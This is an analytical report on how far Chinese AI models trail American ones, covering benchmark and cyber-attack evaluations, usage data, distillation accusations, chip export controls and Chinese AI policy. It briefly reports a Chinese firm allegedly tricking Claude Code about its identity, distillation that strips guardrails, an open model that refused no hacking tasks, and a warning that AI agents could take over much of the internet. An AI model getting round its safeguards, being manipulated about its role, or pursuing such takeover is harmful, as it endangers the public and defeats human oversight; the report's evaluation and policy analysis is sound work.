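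Chinese scores on Epoch's index had stopped rising by then. Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model in July 2025 that scored 145.3. Its Qwen3-Max scored the same in September, K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. The margins of error are several points wide, so these scores can't be used to rank the four models. Over the same months, the best American score rose from 147.4, for xAI's Grok 4 in July, to about 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. The score gap grew from 2 points to nearly 9.

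The standstill had ended by April 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored nearly 152. American labs had kept releasing models too, and Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on average that spring. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found a four-month lag for Chinese open models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

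### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open model at the time, and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That makes the lag about six months, down from the roughly eight months CAISI had found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring.

The improvement may reflect a change in the tests more than progress by Zhipu. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract-reasoning puzzles, on which V4 had done badly. The two models' scores differ by at most about two percentage points on the software, science and mathematics tests that CAISI gave both, and V4 is sometimes ahead. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only at cybersecurity, where it solved 39% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 32% for V4.

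Zhipu rated GLM-5.2's coding ability higher than CAISI did, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, the programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below even Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Investors seemed unconcerned. Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January to $65 billion by mid-July.

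Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks. Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which put it in third place, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

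Kimi K3's best result came from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. A model receives a realistic task with a large collection of files and has to produce something like a spreadsheet or a presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates the model at 1543, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. If these ratings work as Arena's do, graders would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's about 54% of the time. Kimi K2.6, three months older, had scored 816.

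Test preparation probably doesn't explain this result, because Artificial Analysis keeps all AA-Briefcase material private. But Kimi K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, two and a half times as long as Fable 5, and cost an average of $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8.

Two days later the British and American governments published a very different result. Their testers measured how far models could get in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The top US models reached the most serious level of attack on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

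The testers also ran the models against a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 could therefore attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test shows little about how any of the models would do against a well-run company.

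In the same week, Kimi K3 was almost level with the best American models at preparing business documents but far behind them at hacking. Both results stand because they measure different skills. The document result would matter to an employer choosing an AI assistant, and the hacking result would matter to an official worried about attacks on the power grid.

### The lag in cyber capability

AISI has measured the lag in cyber capabilities for longer than most testers. It compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open models in its published results are Chinese. Open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in July 2026 at 4 to 7 months.

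The range is wide partly because AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long attack going, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't at the frontier in hacking even when it was released. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

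AISI warned that this progress might not continue. Its comparison showed open models catching up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and nobody knew how soon an open model would match them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in October the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

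Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. It appeared on 23 October, and Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. It found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, a level no open model had reached before (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). On one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*), but ten attempts each are far too few to say which is better.

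The gap is four months if measured from June to October, or five if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The estimate assumes that Mythos 5 was the first model that could do this well. If Mythos Preview could have matched these results in April, the gap would be about two months longer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sells it, but had to use a version of Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off. This is a fair way to compare the models' abilities, but it understates how differently they behave for ordinary customers. Moonshot's customers get the model that AISI tested, with which a successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic's customers get a model with safeguards,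 and Anthropic can close their accounts. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept a great deal of ability despite whatever Moonshot removed from its training data, though it might have been stronger still without the cut.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to repair their systems. By AISI's figures, they have about five months after a closed model gains a dangerous skill before an open model gains it too.

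American labs already had more capable models. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, which has better security than the others and no route deliberately left open by its designers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it.

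### Which models people use

Chinese companies are well ahead in part of the competition for users. Between 23 and 29 November 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, were Chinese. They processed 166 trillion tokens, 65.8% of the platform's total, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026). The three American models in the top ten processed 18 trillion, or 7.3%. The remaining 27% went to less popular models, which the figures don't break down by country. A year earlier, no Chinese model was among the top nine, and the whole platform handled about 6 trillion tokens a week.

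A single product accounts for much of this lead. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 100 trillion tokens that week, nearly 40% of the total, and its growth made up about two-thirds of that week's increase in Chinese usage. The figures also vary considerably from week to week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that in the previous week American usage had risen almost 30% while Chinese usage fell 6.7%.

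The result is nearly the opposite when measured by spending. Writing code to a given plan accounts for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter. When 刘 ranked models by customer spending, foreign models took seven of the ten places and Chinese models took three. Both rankings can be true because prices differ so widely. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a 100-million-token run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At prices like those, a company that sold nine times as many tokens as its higher-priced rival would earn about an eighth as much.

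Neither ranking measures world market share. OpenRouter doesn't count use through the labs' own apps and direct sales, which probably leaves out more American than Chinese use. It also misses open models that companies run on their own servers, where more of the uncounted use is probably Chinese.

Some members of Congress are worried about companies whose use of Chinese models OpenRouter doesn't record. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended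 keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

A few well-known companies that can buy the best American models still chose Chinese ones for some of their work, so a lag of several months evidently doesn't matter much, at least for that work. These few examples don't show how widespread the practice is.

### The wider gap in autumn 2026

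For most of 2026 Chinese models seemed to be catching up. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily. Such percentages are a poor guide to the gap's size, but their fall suggests that it was shrinking, if the analysts measured it the same way each time. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the model passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, Franzen reported.

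Four days later Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By 30 November non-Chinese models held the top ten places. Kimi K3.1 Pro was eleventh, 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, according to 刘. It was still the highest-ranked Chinese model, although Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max that month. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the gap as 11 to 12 points in early December, probably because it compared Kimi with models like Opus 5.5 rather than with the leader.

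The jump to 12 points came from the change of index, since the models were the same as a few days before. The new version relies more on private and difficult tests, and the old one may have overstated Chinese models' performance. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with a separate set of private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost half. The private results might exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not serve them at full quality. Still, a gap of around 12 points on version 5 could well have existed for months before anyone measured it.

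The other 6 points came from a new American model, Fable 5.2, so they could be part of an ordinary release cycle. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, its July model, so the best Chinese entry in November was in a sense four months old. Something similar happened in the second half of 2025, when Chinese scores stood still, but by the following April the best Chinese score was more than six points higher. Several new Chinese models were due around the end of 2026, including MiniMax's M4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

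It could also be the start of a trend, though probably not one in which Chinese labs are slowing down. If they stay five months behind and American models start improving twice as fast, the score gap will double while the lag stays the same. The jumps AISI saw in April, and OpenAI's progress on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, suggest the frontier sped up in 2026, at least in cybersecurity. Estimates of the lag itself show no clear growth.

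| Models | Ability tested | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, March 2023 to December 2025 | General | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models, January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
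| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | General | 3 | EconoTimes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 5 | AISI |

The shortest of these figures, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, comes from Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index. On that index, Kimi reached the level of an American model within 93 days, even as it fell further behind in points on the company's main index. The estimates vary more between testers than over time. In spring 2026, for example, CAISI's estimate was twice Epoch AI's. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

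Rescoring the July 2026 models on version 5 would show how much of the autumn change came from the models rather than the tests. If Kimi K3 also trails Claude Fable 5 by about 12 points on that version, the change in tests explains most of the difference between July and October.

If the lag is still four to seven months, a Chinese model should match November 2026's Fable 5.2 between March and June 2027. GPT-6 Astra was available by late October, so a Chinese model should also be able to solve Zero Energy by about May. If several new Chinese models have come out by the summer and none has done either, the American lead will have grown in time as well as in points.

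## Why Chinese labs stay close and what could widen the gap

Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, though the gaps in computing power and investment alone would suggest a lag of years. The Center for Technology & Statecraft, as cited by Huxiu, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek by the end of 2026. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures exclude state funds and what large companies in both countries spend from their own profits.

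### Why following costs less than leading

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

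Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average up to the end of 2025. At Epoch's rate, the cost of the same work falls 13-fold in a year, or about 4.5-fold in seven months. Work that cost $100 when an American model could first do it would cost about $22 seven months later.

Besides the cost of running a model, a Chinese lab has to pay to train one, and the evidence on training costs is weaker. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei estimated that these costs fall about fourfold a year, so waiting seven months would cut them by a factor of 2.2. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher estimate, which would cut them by a factor of 11 over the same period. But that estimate leaves out many closed models, because outsiders don't know how much compute went into them.

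Costs fall because chips improve and researchers find better methods, so a follower saves money only if it can get the chips and learn the methods. The leaders also keep releasing cheaper models, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten them less than they seem to. Huxiu's December figures support him. On Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

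### Getting more from each chip

Chinese labs have saved a lot of compute through model design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into small parts called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. In most layers the router picks eight of 256 experts, and one more expert is always active.

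Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many, but it would probably have been a better model than V3, so the real saving is smaller. V3 also still needs enough memory to hold all its experts.

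Attention also takes a lot of compute. It relates each token to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In V3.2, DeepSeek added a small component that uses little compute to score the earlier tokens and select the 2,048 most relevant for full attention. At the end of a 128,000-token document, that is about one-sixtieth of the text. The component still has to score every earlier token, so the total saving is less than sixtyfold.

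*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, as saying that Chinese algorithms had made such calculations simpler "by an order of magnitude". He thinks the chip shortage forced Chinese labs to look for ways to use less compute, while American labs could simply use more. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, made a similar point at a House hearing in April 2026. He noted that American labs and chipmakers also work on efficiency, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely, but said efficiency was much more central to Chinese research.

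These methods help explain how Chinese labs manage with fewer chips. But DeepSeek publishes them, so American labs can adopt them too, as Amodei argued after R1's release.

### Learning from published work

Publication also helps Chinese labs learn from each other. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot could avoid many failed experiments by starting from a design that already worked. Because DeepSeek-V3's weights were open, Moonshot's engineers could also inspect the model, measure how it behaved and test changes.

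American research has also helped Chinese labs stay close. Google researchers introduced the attention-based design behind today's language models in a 2017 paper. Even when a method is unpublished, labs can learn from a product that it works. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained o1, but other labs could see from the model that long chains of reasoning were worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later.

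Papers rarely include the training data, the failed experiments or the practice tasks that labs now build for their agents. American labs have also become more secretive about their best models. It would still be hard for the US government to cut Chinese labs off from published research, because so much of the detailed work on large open models now comes from China.

### What distillation can transfer

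DeepSeek's paper on R1 has some of the clearest public evidence on distillation. DeepSeek's researchers used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models on them. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. The same Qwen model scored only 47% when the researchers trained it by trial and error without R1's examples. But a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% even after training on R1's examples.

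Distillation can transfer a great deal of skill from relatively few examples, but the student model must already be capable. The DeepSeek team concluded that going beyond existing models might still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training, both of which need compute.

A lab that distills a stronger model, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, can copy only what the stronger model outputs. American companies often hide a model's full reasoning and display a summary, which makes the answers less useful for training. Refusals also don't teach the new model how to do the refused tasks. But the new model doesn't have to learn to refuse, because its developer chooses which answers to train on. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that distillation could strip out a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of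 "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

American labs made detailed accusations of distillation in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named those companies in a joint advisory on distillation, along with Alibaba, Zhipu and the Chinese start-up StepFun. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the six companies were doing.

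The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models from countries where the models aren't available. They say teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Zhipu had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its own software work and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

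The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The two House chairs who reported on Chinese models in November agreed, writing that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

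China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited China's progress to "scientific and technological self-reliance", Osmonbekov reported. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the base model had trained on web pages that might include AI-written text.

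The dates in the agencies' case against DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 followed in September, so the list can't be an accurate account of how DeepSeek made R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025. The agencies may have mixed in data that DeepSeek collected for later models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released with open weights, so Moonshot didn't need disguised accounts to learn from it.

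Despite these errors, the separate accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make large-scale distillation very likely. How much it helped is much harder to determine. Even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, but R1's examples show that a small amount can matter greatly at the end of training.

Moonshot's 2026 models give mixed evidence on how much it relies on distillation. In July, Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 at office work but was far behind the best American models at hacking. Moonshot may have distilled a model that answers office questions freely but refuses dangerous ones, or it may have cared more about office customers. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. Anthropic sold Mythos 5 with safeguards, so Moonshot would have struggled to collect many successful attacks from it and probably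 gained at least some of that ability through its own training. Chan's description of distillation as one of several ways to cope with scarce compute fits this record better than the agencies' description of it as the "core".

### Four years of chip controls

The first major US export controls, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The US banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the H20, which was much weaker for training but good at running finished models.

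In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 as well. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, objected that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. It quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money.

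The H200 was a larger concession. The chip was already a generation old when the administration was deciding in late 2025 whether to allow its sale, but IFP found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips of that generation. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese labs make up for their shortage in the short term. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Few arrived, partly because Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese chips.

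Chinese labs also had access to unlicensed chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS judged that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. In October 2026, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggested smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. That would be about 150,000 chips at $20,000 each, the approximate price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek's stock of chips.

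Renting chips in foreign data centres was legal and probably more important than smuggling them. Chinese companies had remote access to computing power equal to a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it predates Washington's November move to block remote access. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Washington and the American labs moving against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month.

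### What Huawei can replace

Huawei is China's best hope of replacing those chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's six million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100 from 2022. At those volumes and performance levels, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, a figure Anthropic also cites. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, 1 to 2% of American production.

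Each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips is equivalent to half an H100, so together they equal about 750,000 H100s. Chinese companies were renting more than that abroad, so cutting off those rentals could deprive them of more computing power than Huawei produces in a year.

Export controls also limit how fast Huawei can improve. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye don't expect China to make its own machines of this kind until after 2030. Huawei is responding mainly by making bigger chips and wiring more of them together, and it plans systems of 8,192 chips. Links between distant chips are slower, which wastes some of the added computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

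Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. By the paper's figures, all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, some 907,000, would provide only about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

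The United States' lead over China in total AI compute is smaller than Huawei's output would suggest, because China still has many Nvidia chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the figure at about seven times.

| What is compared | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute | 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
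| All AI compute | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| OpenAI or Anthropic and ByteDance's AI team | 5 to 1 | Huxiu |
| OpenAI or Anthropic and DeepSeek | 36 to 1 | Huxiu |
| Largest US data centre and Horinger | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |

### How many months a compute advantage is worth

A rough calculation helps to explain why such large advantages produce such a short lag. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls k-fold each year. If both use their compute in the same way, the follower can afford that level after

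t = log R / log k

years. With a ninefold advantage, the lag would be 19 months if costs fall fourfold a year, 10 months if they fall 13-fold and 6 months if they fall 60-fold. Doubling the advantage to 18-fold would add only six, three or two months.

The measured lag of four to eight months is near or below the bottom of that range. Distillation and published research may account for the difference. American labs also use many of their chips to serve customers, so their advantage in research compute may be smaller than their advantage in total compute. The estimates of k are too uncertain to tell these explanations apart. The 13-fold figure is also only a proxy for the cost of training models, because it measures the cost of running them.

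Still, under the formula, Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months would be difficult to achieve with chips alone. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a 12-month lead would require a compute advantage of 13 to one, and a 24-month lead 169 to one. In October 2025 IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If the United States had that advantage in total computing power, its lead would be about 16 months. But chips last for years, so the ratio between the two countries' totals would move towards 31 to one only gradually.

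### Could AI-assisted research widen the lead?

A compute advantage may become more valuable as AI does more of the research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

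Labs are quickly adopting AI for research. At OpenAI, the combined time AI agents worked each day per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 working days between May and October, according to company figures reported by Huxiu. In the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025. The periods differ, but the number of experiments has clearly grown much less than AI labour. Agents may be doing other useful work, or a shortage of chips may be delaying experiments.

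Parrack's estimate also shows diminishing returns. He suggests that a leading US lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. If the same rule held for larger differences, a 36-fold compute advantage would make research about six times as fast.

Such a change would be slow to show up in the lag. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and American labs suddenly double their speed while Chinese labs don't. For the next six months the lag stays the same, because Chinese models are reaching levels that American models reached before the speed-up. After a year the lag is nine months, and Chinese labs would need 18 months at their own pace to reach the current American level. Amodei dates the acceleration to about the summer of 2026. If he is right,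 the stable lag measured that autumn is weak evidence of whether AI-assisted research is widening the gap.

Chinese labs can use AI in their research too. An open model that matches American models from five months earlier should give them much of the help American labs had then, if they have enough chips to run it. MiniMax's alleged use of Claude Code suggests that some of them also use American models directly. Faster progress at the frontier also gives them better models to distill.

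American companies could limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Chinese companies couldn't distill an unreleased model through customer accounts, and its owner could still use it to design the next one. But the labs would lose income they need for chips. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is slightly less than all private AI investment in China in 2025.

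### What the three views predict for 2027

People who want to preserve the American lead should expect the lag to grow in 2027, since Washington has now restricted most of the outside help to Chinese labs that they consider important. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. Forecasts for the lag are more modest. Wang already puts it at six to nine months, and the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the upper limit. The formula above also suggests that the lag will grow by a few months, unless AI-assisted research speeds up American labs much more than Chinese ones.

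Those who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence think a longer lag would matter less. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. On this view, the labs would respond to tighter controls in 2027 with cheaper and more specialised models, and Beijing would keep promoting AI in factories and public services rather than pool the country's chips for one enormous training run.

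Supporters of a slowdown expect that if AI-assisted research widens the American lead, it will also increase the danger. Amodei warned that a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, meaning between March and September 2027. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down before then by limiting its research spending to about twice China's, and still move ahead. It could use the rest of its compute for safety, security and running AI throughout the economy.

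## A national strategy or many competing labs

Tighter chip controls could lead Beijing to pool the country's chips and give them to one lab, or they could leave dozens of companies to cope separately. Which outcome is more likely depends on who is in charge of Chinese AI, and close observers of the industry disagree about that.

One hypothesis is that the Chinese government directs a national AI effort, setting the goal and deciding which labs get chips and money. The other is that China has many separate companies that choose their own projects and compete for customers.

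| | A directed effort predicts | A diffuse ecosystem predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The state pools it for a few large projects | Each company buys or rents its own |
| Companies | The state picks a champion | Newcomers keep entering and some labs give up |
| Work | Labs divide the tasks between them | Labs build similar models and undercut each other |
| Money | Most of it comes from the state | Most of it is private, and early investors cash out |

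Many rival companies doing the same work is evidence against central direction, but it is compatible with a lot of state support. China's solar industry grew up with heavy government support and still has too many manufacturers. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short pieces by specialists, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University says these manufacturers can make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, more than three times what China installed in 2025.

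### What the official plans ask for

China's main national programme for AI is AI Plus, which the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, sent to every province and ministry in August 2025. It covers six areas, including science, industry, consumer goods and public administration. Its headline targets are for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

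The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the second target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. The original wording is narrower. The devices it covers include AI-powered phones, computers, cars and household appliances, so a family might count towards the target by replacing an old phone with an AI-powered one. None of the numerical targets concerns how capable Chinese models should be.

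The State Council promises model developers mostly background support, such as better datasets, shared computing and "patient capital". It encourages research along several technical paths and names no company to lead it. Under a later plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials are to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". This programme is designed to spread AI through industry and is poorly suited to concentrating resources on one frontier lab.

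The five-year plan that the government adopted in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in its 2021 predecessor, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. Readers disagree about its tone. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation and sees a sharper concern with security. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), published a few weeks later, found the tone "remarkably subdued". Both could be right if Beijing is ambitious about using AI but cautious about the frontier. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly describes the plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research.

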